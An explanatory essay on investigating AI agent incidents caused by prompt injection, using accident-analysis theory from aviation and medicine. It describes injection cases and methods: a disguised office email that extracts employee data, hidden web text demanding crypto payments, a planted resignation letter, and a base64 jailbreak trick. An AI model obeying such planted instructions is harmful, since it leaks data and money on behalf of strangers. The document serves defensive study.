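# Agent error or system failure: how to analyse incidents in which an AI agent was manipulated

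## How an AI agent is tricked by what it reads, and what an investigation is for

An AI agent is a language model with software and tools that let it act for a user, for example by searching a mailbox, editing a file or paying a bill. Most of this work requires the agent to read emails, web pages or documents that other people wrote. A prompt injection is an instruction that a third party places in such material to make the agent do something its user did not ask for.

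When an injection harms someone, an investigator can treat the event as the agent's mistake, or as a failure of the surrounding system, which let one mistake do damage. Investigators of air crashes, hospital errors and industrial accidents developed both approaches to deal with mistakes by pilots, nurses and plant workers. For a manipulated agent, the two approaches lead to different repairs, made by different people.

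### The parts of an agent

An agent has a developer, who trains the model, a deployer, who builds it into a product or workplace, and a user, who gives the agent tasks. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

The model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a mailbox or send anything on its own. Scaffolding, the ordinary program code around the model, connects it to tools that can. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes the main jobs of this code. The scaffolding combines the system prompt (standing instructions that come with the product) with the user's request and any tool results, and it puts the model's output into a form that a tool accepts. It may also run checks, such as scanning a tool for malicious instructions.

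Tools are the services an agent can use, such as mail, a calendar, a browser or a company's expense software. Permissions determine what it can do with them. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes settings that let a user mark each action as always allowed, subject to approval or blocked. An agent might read a calendar freely but need the user's approval before sending an invitation.

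The same account uses an expenses claim to show how outside text enters an agent's input. A user asks the agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The scaffolding assembles the first input from the system prompt, a list of available tools and the request, all of which come from people entitled to direct the agent. The model outputs a plan and a first step, which is to transcribe the photographed receipts. The transcription adds text written by hotels and restaurants to the input. The model then produces a call that submits the hotel bill, the expense system flags the charge for exceeding a nightly cap, and that message is also added to the input. Nothing the model has read gives the amount of the cap, so the agent asks the user whether to fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive. The user agrees, and the scaffolding adds the policy, which any colleague with access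 to the drive could have edited. The agent repeats this cycle of planning, acting and reading the result until it finishes the task or needs another answer from the user.

By that point the user's own words make up a small part of the input. An agent that works inside a web browser reads text from even more sources. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) lists attachments, calendar invitations, forums, social media posts and arbitrary web pages among them.

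### Why an injected instruction can work

All of this text reaches the model as one sequence of tokens (words and word fragments), and the model predicts what should come next. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In that attack, an attacker types database commands into a web form that expects a surname, for example, and a badly written site passes them to the database, which executes them. A "parameterised query" prevents this by keeping the contents of the form separate from the command, so the database engine cannot execute them, whatever they contain.

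A language model has no equivalent way to separate instructions from data. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that instructs a model to score a CV and includes the CV in the prompt. If the candidate has hidden an instruction in the CV to approve them for interview, the model receives it as text in the same prompt as the recruiter's instruction.

Telephone networks once had a similar weakness. Phone switches received control signals over the same line as callers' voices, so a person who whistled the right tone could give the switch a command. According to Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), this was fixed only when AT&T redesigned the switch and a 1980s standard gave control signals their own channel. Current language models still receive instructions and data through the same channel.

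Models rely instead on learned behaviour. Developers train them to give priority to the system prompt and the user, and deployers can mark outside content as data. Both measures make an attack less likely to succeed, but neither rules it out, because the model handles the markings by prediction, as it does everything else. The results in late 2026 are mixed. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that attacks reused from a public contest succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They also built a stronger automated attacker that could still reliably get models with a good record on such tests to follow instructions planted in a tool's output.

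Prompt injection is a different problem from jailbreaking. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, and tries to get a model past its safety training. In an injection the attacker is a third party and the user is often the victim. This changes where an investigator has to look. After a jailbreak the user's messages contain the attack. After an injection they may be entirely innocent, and there may not be any: Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, notes that some attacks may need no direct input from the user. ("Indirect" is the usual label for injections that arrive through content, as opposed to ones an attacker types in.)

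### An injection that reads like office mail

Early prompt injections were direct orders to AI agents. An attacker could add them to a Wikipedia article, and the models of the time often followed them. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a later example, an email about restructuring materials, which outside security researchers reported to the company in 2025. In testing, the email worked against ChatGPT 50% of the time with one particular user request, which told the agent to do deep research on the day's emails and check every source that might be relevant to a new-employee process. OpenAI does not give the number of trials.

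The attacker's email opens with a pleasantry and mentions a meeting the week before, as though the recipient had asked for the material. A list of action items follows. Two are office chores, one about role descriptions and one about budgets. The harmful item, which concerns an employee's name and address, has the same tone and format. The attacker mentions the recipient's assistant only after the list, claiming that it already has full authorisation to process employee profiles and that the details should go to a compliance system that will verify them. The attacker never tells the agent to ignore its earlier instructions, and a colleague skimming the message might see nothing odd.

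The wording of the user's request probably helped the attack by giving the agent wide latitude. OpenAI advises users of its Atlas browser against broad requests because they make it easier for hidden content to influence the agent. Filters are a weak remedy for this kind of email. Some deployers use software to sort incoming text into malicious and ordinary before the agent reads it, but OpenAI reports that such software does not usually catch fully developed attacks. Recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the context that would expose it.

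Criminals have begun to use injections on the open web. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported in July that the security company Zscaler had documented two live campaigns. In one, a fake documentation page for a Python software library contained text, invisible to human visitors, that told coding agents to buy a $3 licence key by paying into the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. Zscaler then tested its own agent on the campaigns' sites in a sandbox, using 26 different models, and four made the payment. The test does not show how many real agents paid. Much of the text that people hide on web pages for AI systems to read is less sinister. SecurityWeek described a Google scan of archived public websites that found pranks, search-engine tricks and attempts to keep agents away, along with some malicious attacks.

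### The running example

Several later sections use one invented case. A company gives each employee an email assistant that can read that employee's mailbox, search company files and send messages. The deployer has switched on all three abilities and requires no confirmation for any of them.

1. An outsider sends an employee an email that contains an injected instruction, in the style of the restructuring email.
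2. The employee asks the assistant to summarise the morning's unread mail.
3. The scaffolding fetches the messages and adds them to the model's input, the hostile one included.
4. The model's next output is a search of the company's files for a confidential document, and the scaffolding runs it.
5. The model then produces a call that sends the document to the outsider's address. The scaffolding runs that too.
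6. The employee receives a summary of the mail and notices nothing.

This scenario is plausible. OpenAI describes a similar hypothetical, in which an agent asked to summarise unread email forwards tax documents to a stranger. The company also published a demonstration of an attack that its automated attacker discovered. A planted email instructed the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, it found the email and sent the resignation letter instead. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in October that the security company Barracuda had found real phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as human readers.

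In terms OpenAI borrows from security engineering, an attacker needs a source (a way to influence the system) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). In this case, the source is a mailbox that anyone can write to, and the sink is the agent's ability to send messages. The leak required both, and the company had reasons for wanting each.

### Incidents and hazards

The most widely shared definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. In the wording of OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an AI incident is "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which "the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four kinds of harm:

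- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event of the same sort that "could plausibly lead to" an incident.

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), the paper that introduced the definitions, counts financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation as harm to property. The running example is therefore an incident if the leaked file loses the company money or damages its reputation. Had the mail server blocked the outgoing message, it would have been a near miss, which the paper classes as a hazard.

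A case from December 2026 counts as a hazard. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes how the Chinese cloud provider's official command-line tool returned error responses instructing AI agents to send back the computer's login name, its public IP address and the instructions the agent was working under. Alibaba Cloud called this a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and said it would stop. No evidence has emerged that any agent complied.

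Perset and Aranda go further and count elements of an AI system's design, training and operating context as hazards. On that reading, the email assistant was a hazard from the day the deployer switched it on, before anyone had written a hostile email.

### Three purposes of an inquiry

After the leak, the company and others could open an inquiry to prevent a repeat, to decide who is liable for the loss, or to decide whether to discipline someone.

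Aviation rules separate the first of these from the rest. *Annex 13* (2024), the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) standard for investigating aircraft accidents, makes prevention the sole objective of a safety investigation and excludes apportioning blame or liability. Investigators taking this approach to the leak would look for a change that would stop the next hostile email from causing a loss, and they could recommend it even if nobody had done anything wrong.

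Liability concerns who must pay. The outsider is the obvious candidate but usually cannot be made to, and whether the developer, the deployer or conceivably the employee is liable depends on contracts and legal duties. A disciplinary inquiry has the narrower purpose of determining whether a particular person broke a rule, for example whether an administrator approved the assistant's access to company files without the required review. An employer cannot discipline a model in this sense. A developer who retrains a model after a leak so that it resists such emails is taking a preventive measure, even if it looks like correcting an offender.

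The three inquiries interfere with each other because they draw on the same evidence. Ezell and colleagues point out that an agent's chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works, would help explain how an injection succeeded. Public incident databases usually lack these records because reporting is voluntary and the records can be sensitive. The developer and the deployer hold them, but they are also the likely targets of a claim for damages, so they have a reason to withhold the records from any inquiry that might lead to one.

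### What depends on the answer

Both descriptions of the running example are accurate. The model followed a stranger's instruction, and the assistant was able to send out company files without any check. The open question is which description should guide the repair.

If the leak was mainly the agent's mistake, the developer has to retrain the model, and the deployer waits for the new version. This approach has some support, since OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because safety training causes the agent to refuse. If the leak was mainly a system failure, the deployer has to limit where the assistant can send things or what it can search while it handles mail from strangers. Anthropic leans towards this second view, warning that attackers can exploit even a well-trained model through a poorly configured harness (its word for the model's instructions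 and guardrails) or an overly permissive tool.

Retraining the assistant and restricting it both have drawbacks. If a company relies on retraining alone, the assistant still has the same access when an email gets through. Restrictions make the assistant less useful every day, even when nobody attacks.

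## Blaming the person or examining the system: two ways to investigate an accident

In *Human error* (Reason, 2000), an article for doctors, the psychologist James Reason called the two ways of explaining an accident the person approach and the system approach.

An investigator who takes the person approach focuses on the unsafe acts of people at the "sharp end", such as nurses, surgeons and pilots, whom accident researchers often call "operators". The investigator attributes these acts to mental causes such as forgetfulness, inattention, carelessness or recklessness, so the remedies aim to make behaviour less variable. Reason's examples are posters that play on fear, extra procedures, disciplinary measures, threats of litigation, retraining, and naming and shaming.

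An investigator who takes the system approach expects people to make mistakes, even in the best organisations, and treats a mistake as a consequence of earlier conditions, such as recurring traps in the workplace and the management decisions that produced them. After an accident, the investigator asks how and why the defences failed, and recommends stronger defences and better working conditions.

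The person approach often involves blame, and Reason thinks its followers tend to treat errors as moral failings. But someone can take this approach without blaming anyone. A manager who sends a nurse on a training course without reproach still treats the nurse as the source of the problem.

### The case for correcting the person

Reason offers only weak arguments for the person approach, and there are better ones. He writes that blaming an individual is more satisfying than blaming an institution, and that it suits managers and, at least in Britain, the law.

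People differ in care and preparation, and the difference can save lives. *Engineering a Safer World*, a book by the MIT aeronautics professor Nancy Leveson, gives an example from June 1972, when a cargo door opened in flight on an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. The aircraft lost part of its cabin floor and the control cables that ran through it. The pilot, Bryce McCormick, landed safely. He had taught himself to fly the aircraft on its engines alone because he worried that the floor might collapse this way. He then recommended the same training for every DC-10 pilot.

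Reason's later book chapter, *Individual and Collective Mindfulness*, gives more attention to front-line skill. It describes a heart operation on a baby in which the surgeon left a swab in the chest and ignored the scrub nurse's repeated warnings that her count was one short. After ten minutes the nurse refused to hand over any more instruments, and the surgeon had to look for the swab, which had been pressing on a coronary artery.

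Correcting a person is also quick and cheap. A hospital can retrain a nurse within days, while redesigning equipment or improving staffing takes money and the agreement of people who may see no reason to change. As Reason points out, nurses and junior doctors can rarely change the system, but they still need help dealing with its risks. In 2005 the UK's National Patient Safety Agency set up training that taught nurses to spot risky situations by considering their own state, the context and the task. Nurses' feedback was mostly positive, which is weaker evidence than a fall in injuries would be.

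Retraining one person achieves little if the next person faces the same trap. According to Reason, similar circumstances provoke similar errors in different people, and the best people often make the worst mistakes. He cites a finding from aviation maintenance that about 90% of quality lapses were blameless. Fear of punishment also discourages staff from reporting near misses, so the organisation does not learn where the traps are. He therefore calls for a "just culture", in which everyone understands the line between blameless and blameworthy acts.

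Relying on capable individuals can also keep an organisation from fixing its underlying problems. Reason's later chapter cites researchers who observed 26 nurses at nine hospitals dealing with problems such as missing equipment. On 93% of occasions, the nurses found a short-term fix and did not address the cause. Each fix helped a patient but also hid the problem from managers who could have solved it.

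### Active failures, latent conditions and Swiss cheese

The system approach distinguishes active failures from latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or machine, and their effect is usually short-lived. Latent conditions are older weaknesses that designers, procedure writers and managers have introduced into the system, sometimes through decisions that were not mistaken. Some of these conditions, such as understaffing and fatigue, make errors more likely, while others leave lasting gaps in the defences, such as an alarm that nobody trusts.

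A death at the Queen's Medical Centre in Nottingham in 2001, which Reason analyses in his later chapter, involved both. A junior doctor injected the chemotherapy drug vincristine into the spine of an 18-year-old who had largely recovered from leukaemia. Vincristine is meant to be injected into a vein, and in the spine it usually causes irreversible nerve damage. The patient died about three weeks later.

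The active failures took minutes. The supervising registrar read out the patient's name, the drug and the dose from the syringe, but not the route. He missed the warning on the label, and when the junior doctor asked whether the vincristine was for the spine, he did not grasp why the question mattered. The latent conditions were already in place. The registrar had been in the post for three days and was not supposed to do clinical work for two weeks. No senior doctor was nearby. The hospital's protocol required the patient's two drugs to come in separate packages on separate days, but a colleague had put them together because the patient often missed appointments.

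Reason pictures an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese. A slice might be an alarm, a trained nurse or a rule about packaging. Every slice has holes, which open, close and move. A hole in one slice normally does no harm because another slice stops the error. An accident happens when holes in many slices line up for a moment and a hazard passes through all of them. Reason also compares active failures to mosquitoes, which keep coming however many people swat, and latent conditions to the swamp where they breed. Managers can rarely predict the next active failure, but they can find and remove latent conditions before anyone is hurt.

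The model can lead people to underestimate the probability of an accident. Reason wrote elsewhere that the chance of a hazard passing through gaps in all the defences at once is very small. Leveson objects that this treats the gaps as independent. Suppose a plant has four safeguards, each out of service one day in ten. If the breakdowns are unrelated, all four will be out together one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years, but if the same budget cut causes all the breakdowns, they will be out together one day in ten.

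Something like the shared budget cut happened at the Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, where a gas leak in December 1984 killed 2,000 people by conservative estimates. The refrigeration unit, the gas scrubber and the flare tower should have limited a leak, but all three were out of operation. The plant was losing money, and its managers had turned off the refrigeration to cut costs and halved the maintenance and operating staff.

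### The landing-gear levers

During the Second World War, B-17 bombers had a disproportionate number of crash landings. Pilots were retracting the wheels when they meant to retract the flaps, the wing panels that help an aircraft fly slowly, a mistake that could easily be put down to pilot error. Alphonse Chapanis, a young psychology graduate who joined the US Army Air Force's medical laboratory in 1942, examined the cockpit. According to *State of science*, a review of research on human error (Read, Shorrock and colleagues, 2021), he found that the two controls had identical switches, sat next to each other and were used one after the other, at one of the busiest moments of a flight.

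Chapanis also compared the B-17 with the C-47, a transport aircraft, according to The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (2022). The C-47's two controls were further apart and worked very differently, and its pilots did not make the mistake. If carelessness had been the main cause, C-47 pilots should have made it too.

He attached a small rubber-tyred wheel to the landing-gear lever and a small wedge to the flap lever, so that pilots could tell them apart by touch. B-17 pilots almost stopped confusing the two levers, and after the war the shaped controls became standard worldwide.

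Paul Fitts and Richard Jones extended this work in 1947. Practically all the pilots they asked, whatever their experience or skill, said they sometimes made errors with cockpit controls. Fitts and Jones concluded that designing controls to suit people would substantially reduce accidents, and they put "pilot error" in quotation marks. The full title of a companion report, the U.S. Air Force's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), also puts the phrase in quotation marks. For that report, researchers collected accounts of 270 mistakes in reading instruments in order to design better instruments.

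Dismissing careless pilots cannot eliminate a mistake that nearly every pilot makes. Investigators now use a "substitution test", in which they ask whether another competent person would have done the same. More training was also unlikely to help, because skilled and experienced pilots reported the same trouble. The fix, however, applied only to one pair of levers. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that pilots have continued to select the wrong switches since the 1940s, and that modern cockpits have added confusion between the modes of automated systems.

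### Judging an act by what the person knew

Hindsight bias is the tendency, after learning an outcome, to see it as more foreseeable than it was. Leveson summarises the safety researcher Sidney Dekker's list of its effects on accident investigation. Investigators reason backwards from the loss to a simple cause. They overestimate how likely the outcome looked beforehand and misjudge how prominent the crucial information was at the time. They assume that a bad outcome must have followed from bad decisions. They also give broken rules too much weight. Staff often depart from written procedures, almost always without trouble, and the departure looks like a cause only after an accident.

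Dekker's remedy is to explain why the act made sense to the person at the time. The investigator reconstructs what the person knew, wanted and could see, and continues until these explain the act. This principle is called local rationality. It draws on Herbert Simon's work in the 1950s on how people make decisions with limited knowledge.

Anyone who knows how the Nottingham case ended will hear the junior doctor's question as a warning. But the registrar believed that the hospital's safeguards would never let drugs for two different routes reach him in the same package. Reason suggests that stating the route would therefore have seemed as unnecessary to him as recommending a spoon to someone with a bowl of soup. This explanation identifies things to change, such as the packaging and the registrar's induction, whereas a finding that he "failed to check" would have identified only the registrar.

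The MIT OpenCourseWare course notes *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* turn the principle into a working assumption that nobody comes to work to do a bad job. This is a sensible place to start, but it can be wrong. Some unsafe acts are egregious, as Reason accepts, and a few are deliberate. Union Carbide's lawyers argued that a saboteur had caused the Bhopal leak. Explaining why an act made sense also doesn't show that it was acceptable.

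### Accidents in which every part works

Reason's model explains accidents by weaknesses in defences. Leveson argues that an accident can happen without any part failing, and her example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. As expected, its landing legs produced stray signals when they unfolded during the descent. The onboard software treated these signals as touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines too early, so the spacecraft crashed. The designers had not considered how the legs and the software would interact.

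Engineers call a part reliable if it does what its specification requires. By that standard the legs and the software were both reliable. Making them more reliable would not have saved the spacecraft, because safety depends on how the parts behave together.

Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. In her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident results when a system does not enforce a safety constraint, meaning a limit on how it may behave. For the lander, the constraint was a maximum force of impact, and at Bhopal it was that water must not touch the stored chemical. Hardware, software, managers and regulators can all enforce constraints, and they form a hierarchy in which each level directs the one below and needs feedback from it. Each of these controllers works from a "process model", its picture of the current state of what it controls.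 The lander software's process model was wrong because the software had registered a landing that had not happened.

CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is the method for applying this model to an accident. The investigator names the hazard and the constraint that the system failed to enforce, begins with the physical events, and works outwards to everyone who should have controlled them. At each level, the investigator asks:

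- What were this person's or organisation's safety responsibilities?
- Which unsafe control actions did they take, including necessary actions that they left out?
- In what context did they make those decisions?
- What was wrong with their picture of the situation?

The investigator also looks for missing feedback and poor coordination between levels.

The MIT OpenCourseWare notes apply these questions to Comair flight 5191, which used the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006. Nothing on the aircraft had failed, but the runway was too short for it to take off safely. The table gives a selection from the analysis by Paul Nelson, a Comair pilot and human factors specialist.

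| Level | Responsibility | Unsafe control action | Mistaken belief | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight crew | Take off from the planned runway | Taxied to runway 26 instead of 22 and did not check the compass against the runway heading | That they were on runway 22 and their airport chart was accurate | Darkness, lack of sleep, two runways that looked alike from that position |
| Tower controller | Monitor aircraft on the ground | Cleared the take-off while the aircraft was at the wrong runway | That the aircraft had reached runway 22 | One tired controller doing both tower and radar work |
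| Control facility | Schedule enough controllers | Did not staff tower and radar separately | That spoken guidance requiring two controllers was only a preference | Ignored requests for staff, small overtime budget |
| Airline | Give crews all the information they need | Left the notice of local airport changes out of the flight papers | That the airport's broadcast to pilots would include it | Bankruptcy |
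| Airport authority | Mark taxiway changes clearly | Changed a taxiway with minimal signs | That following federal guidelines was safe enough | Full compliance at the last three inspections |

The beliefs show how the levels depended on each other. The airport relied on the system of notices to tell pilots that their charts were out of date. The airline relied on the broadcast to pass on local notices, but the controller had left some of them out, so the crew never learned that the taxi route had changed. An investigator who looked only at the crew would have found that they had failed to check the compass, but might have missed that news of the change never reached them.

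Many investigators use a simpler tool, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which began in aviation and draws on Reason's work. It sorts findings into four levels: unsafe acts, preconditions for those acts, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. Read and colleagues class it as a human error method because it starts from human behaviour rather than the system as a whole.

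### Where an inquiry stops

Every cause has an earlier cause, so critics can say that an inquiry into the system has no natural end. After the Bhopal disaster, for example, Union Carbide and the Indian government both blamed a worker who washed out pipes without a safety disc in place. But inserting the disc was the maintenance department's job, and the maintenance sheet did not mention it. A supervisor should have overseen the washing, but the company had cut that post because demand for the chemical made there had fallen. An investigator could go further back, to the agricultural policies that brought the plant to India.

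Jens Rasmussen, an influential safety researcher, gave several reasons why investigators stop looking for earlier causes when they do. They may have reached a familiar kind of event, a departure from a standard, or the first thing that someone could correct. They may also run out of information, often when they reach a person's decision, because it is hard to trace what caused it. This helps explain why front-line workers so often get the blame.

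Leveson adds that some stopping points in an investigation are politically convenient. After the US Air Force shot down a US Army helicopter over Iraq in 1994, the official report recorded that the helicopter pilots had not switched to the required radio frequency. It left out that their commander had made an exception to this requirement, so the pilots were following orders.

The objection also applies to the person approach, which has to stop somewhere too and usually stops at the last person to act. As a practical rule, an inquiry meant to prevent accidents can keep tracing causes back for as long as it finds something that somebody could change and that would prevent other accidents as well.

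The DC-10 shows how dangerous it can be to stop looking for causes too early. After the near-disaster over Windsor, the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the cargo door, and looked for a way to stop handlers from forcing it. Federal investigators and a subcontractor's engineers had recommended changes to the aircraft's design. In March 1974 a cargo door opened on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, the floor collapsed, and 346 people died. The US aviation regulator ordered modifications that removed the hazard only after this crash. This criticism doesn't depend on hindsight, because the recommendations came before the Paris crash.

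The rule still leaves some choice, because people can disagree about what can be changed and with what trade-offs. Read and colleagues accept that analysts must always draw a boundary for a particular purpose. Good investigators state where they stopped and why, so that others can challenge the decision.

### Whether investigators find what they look for

An accident model can filter what investigators consider, as Leveson (2004) acknowledges. The 1995 crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, shows how much choice investigators have in identifying causes. The pilot asked to fly an approach using a radio beacon called Rozo and then typed "R" into the flight computer. This selected a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains.

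Nobody disputes those facts, but *Engineering a Safer World* lists seven plausible explanations of how they are connected, including a hurried pilot, a missing check by the second pilot, a chart that used a different code from the computer, a badly designed display, and the lack of an international standard. The Colombian investigators named four causes, all about the crew, and listed the computer's design only as a contributory factor.

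This problem also affects the system approach. Hindsight can make a manager's decisions look as foolish as a pilot's. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes state that accidents almost always involve flawed management decisions, equipment design, safety culture and regulation. An analyst who expects to find these flaws will find them after any accident, and could probably find them at airports where nothing has gone wrong. Nelson's analysis includes bankruptcy, but this does not show how much it mattered, because an airline can operate in bankruptcy for a long time without its crews using the wrong runway.

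Defenders of examining the system can reply that considering too few causes does more damage than considering too many. The US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft between 1952 and 1966, and investigators blamed pilots for most of the accidents. When its early ballistic missiles also kept exploding, there were no pilots to blame, and the Air Force began to treat safety as a property of the whole system. Common statistics that attribute 70% to 80% of aircraft accidents to pilot error may reflect the same bias towards blaming pilots. Investigators are more likely to blame the front-line worker when they know less about an accident.

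A better reply is that some findings can be tested. Leveson describes how railway managers in the nineteenth-century United States blamed careless workers for thousands of deaths among men coupling wagons by hand. In 1893 Congress passed a law requiring automatic couplers, which cost the railways some $50 million, and three years later *Scientific American* reported that the death rate had dropped by 35%. Chapanis could also test his finding, by comparing two aircraft and then changing one of them. Both kinds of accident were frequent and had a simple mechanical remedy. Investigators can seldom make such a comparison for a rare crash with a dozen contributing factors, such as the one at Lexington, so their analysis depends more on judgement.

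### Whether to keep the term "human error"

Many researchers who favour the system approach want to abandon the phrase "human error". Hollnagel and Amalberti (2001) argue that investigators should study variability in human performance, which produces successes as well as accidents. They also point out that people use "human error" to mean the cause of an accident, the act itself or the resulting harm. Investigators who use it to mean the cause tend to end their inquiry there.

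Defenders of the term "error" point out that everyone understands it and that it separates honest mistakes from deliberate violations, which can reduce unfair blame. Designers have also used lists of common errors to improve equipment. Read and colleagues describe three groups of specialists. Some keep the term because they think people must talk about error to learn from it. Others reject the concept but use the word with outsiders for convenience. A growing number avoid the term altogether, and Read and colleagues agree with them, recommending neutral words such as "decision" and "action".

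Supporters of the system approach also disagree about how it should develop. Erik Hollnagel contrasts "Safety-I", which concentrates on preventing failures, with "Safety-II", which studies how work usually goes right. *Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) argues in reply that Hollnagel's "Safety-I" bears little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. Everyday practice has changed less than this debate might suggest. *Implementing CAST and Designing the STAMP-Enhanced Learning And Reporting System* (Wong, 2021) found that in-depth analyses of healthcare incidents still often concentrate on front-line error and blame.

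Read and colleagues see some value in "error" as a psychological term for behaviour that departs from what the person intended. The B-17 pilots made an error in this sense, since they meant to raise the flaps but raised the wheels. The term doesn't fit the Nottingham registrar, who did what he intended but misunderstood the situation. A lever that feels different helps someone who already knows which control to use, but the registrar needed either correct information or a syringe that would not connect to a spinal needle.

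## What "agent error" means when the agent is a model

An investigator who writes "agent error" in a report on the email assistant could be making any of three claims:

- The agent's processing went wrong at a step that the investigator can identify.
- The model failed to meet its specification, meaning whatever its developer had promised or required of it.
- The agent is to blame for the leak.

When investigators find that a person made an error, such as a nurse giving the wrong dose, they can easily go on to conclude that she fell below the standard of her job, and then that she deserves a reprimand. When the agent is a model, one of these claims can be true without the others.

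The assistant's processing plainly went wrong. The employee asked for a summary of the morning's mail, but the model's next output was a search for a confidential file. An investigator with the logs can find that output.

Whether the model missed its specification depends on how the developer wrote it. A rule such as "never act on instructions found in an email" makes every successful injection a breach. A rate such as "resist 99% of the attacks in this test set" allows some attacks to succeed, so one success doesn't show that the model fell short. A developer may also deny that a successful attack breaches the specification at all. Constantin (2026) reported in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* that a researcher had tricked Anthropic's coding agent into running an attacker's code up to 80% of the time. Anthropic held that the agent was working as designed. Critics who call that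 design poor are objecting to the specification.

Blame normally requires someone who knew or should have known better, and who can answer for the act. A model cannot pay damages or lose a licence, and a company that "blames" it has only described where the trouble appeared. The assistant could therefore have made an error at an identifiable step even though it met its specification and deserves no blame.

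Official forms for reporting incidents do not always separate these claims. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several. On the European Commission's form, reporters describe what went wrong with the system and the likely cause, and leave root causes to a final report. The OECD's form distinguishes a direct cause from a contributing factor. A model that followed an injected instruction would presumably count as a direct cause, even if it performed exactly as its developer had said it would.

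### Finding the step that went wrong

Ezell and colleagues offer a framework for the claim about processing. They sort the causes of an incident into system factors, which stay the same wherever people use the agent; contextual factors, which belong to a particular deployment or task; and cognitive errors, which are flaws in how the agent takes in information, interprets it, chooses what to do and does it.

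Their example is a coding assistant that has to add payments to a website through the payment company Stripe. If it overlooks a payment route that already exists in the code and plans a duplicate, it makes an error of observation. If it misses that a subscription means billing customers repeatedly, it makes an error of understanding. It makes an error of decision if it builds its own card form when Stripe offers a safer one, and an error of action if it leaves out the code that handles failed payments.

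The table applies the same categories to the email assistant. Its findings are possibilities for an investigator to check against the logs, and several could be true at once.

| Kind of cause | What it covers | Possible finding |
|---|---|---|
| System factor | Training data and feedback, learning method, system prompt, scaffolding | The scaffolding did not mark email text as coming from outside |
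| Contextual factor | The task, the tools, the information the agent reads | The mailbox held a hostile email, and the assistant could send files without confirmation |
| Observation error | Overlooking an input, or giving attention to the wrong one | The model's written reasoning never mentions that the sender is outside the company |
| Understanding error | Misjudging what an input means for the task | The reasoning treats the email as a request from the employee |
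| Decision error | Choosing badly between courses of action | The reasoning identifies a stranger's instruction and still puts it ahead of the summary |
| Action error | Carrying out a chosen step wrongly | The model plans to send the file to the employee but enters the outsider's address |

The first two rows help explain the other four. Ezell and colleagues place cognitive errors nearest to the incident, but hold that system and contextual factors produce them. They use "cognitive error" as an analytic category for flaws in an agent's outputs and behaviour, without implying that the agent has a human-like mind. So "the agent misunderstood the email" is shorthand for a pattern in what it wrote and did.

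The shorthand is useful when it suggests something to test. Some models have complied with harmful requests in base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits, that they would refuse in plain English. Ezell and colleagues class this as a failure of understanding. An investigator who accepts that label has a reason to check whether other disguises, such as a less common language, also work.

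Some causes fit more than one category. For example, the reward function, which scores a model's behaviour during training, is part of the system but also encodes the goal of a task. Ezell and colleagues advise analysts to put such a cause in whichever category best helps them find a fix.

Outsiders often cannot tell which finding is right. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) describe labelling 41 publicly reported incidents with the help of experts. The labels covered each system's purpose, technology and technical failures. Annotators marked each label as "known" or "potential", and about 51% were only potential. The share for failures alone was probably higher, since a system's purpose is usually obvious from a news report. The incidents also had nearly four listed technical failures each on average, so an analysis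 that looks for a single failure is likely to miss others.

The developer's logs can narrow the possible explanations for an error without settling which is right. A model's written reasoning can contain a false assumption or an explicit plan, but it can also omit or misstate what led to the action.

### The model as a designed part

In the accidents that Reason and Leveson studied, the person at the controls was not something that the organisation had made. A model is, and this leads to an argument that its errors belong on the system side of the divide:

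1. A developer built the model, choosing its training data, the feedback it received and the learning method.
2. What the model does in a given case depends on the result of that training, on its input, and on the software and settings under which it runs, which usually include some randomness.
3. An error in its processing is therefore an outcome of its design, brought out by a particular input.
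4. The system approach already treats weaknesses that designers introduce as latent conditions.
5. The model's error is therefore partly a latent condition, and the old line between the worker and the workplace no longer separates the person from the system.

The line moves to the boundary between organisations. For the email assistant, it runs between the developer and the deployer.

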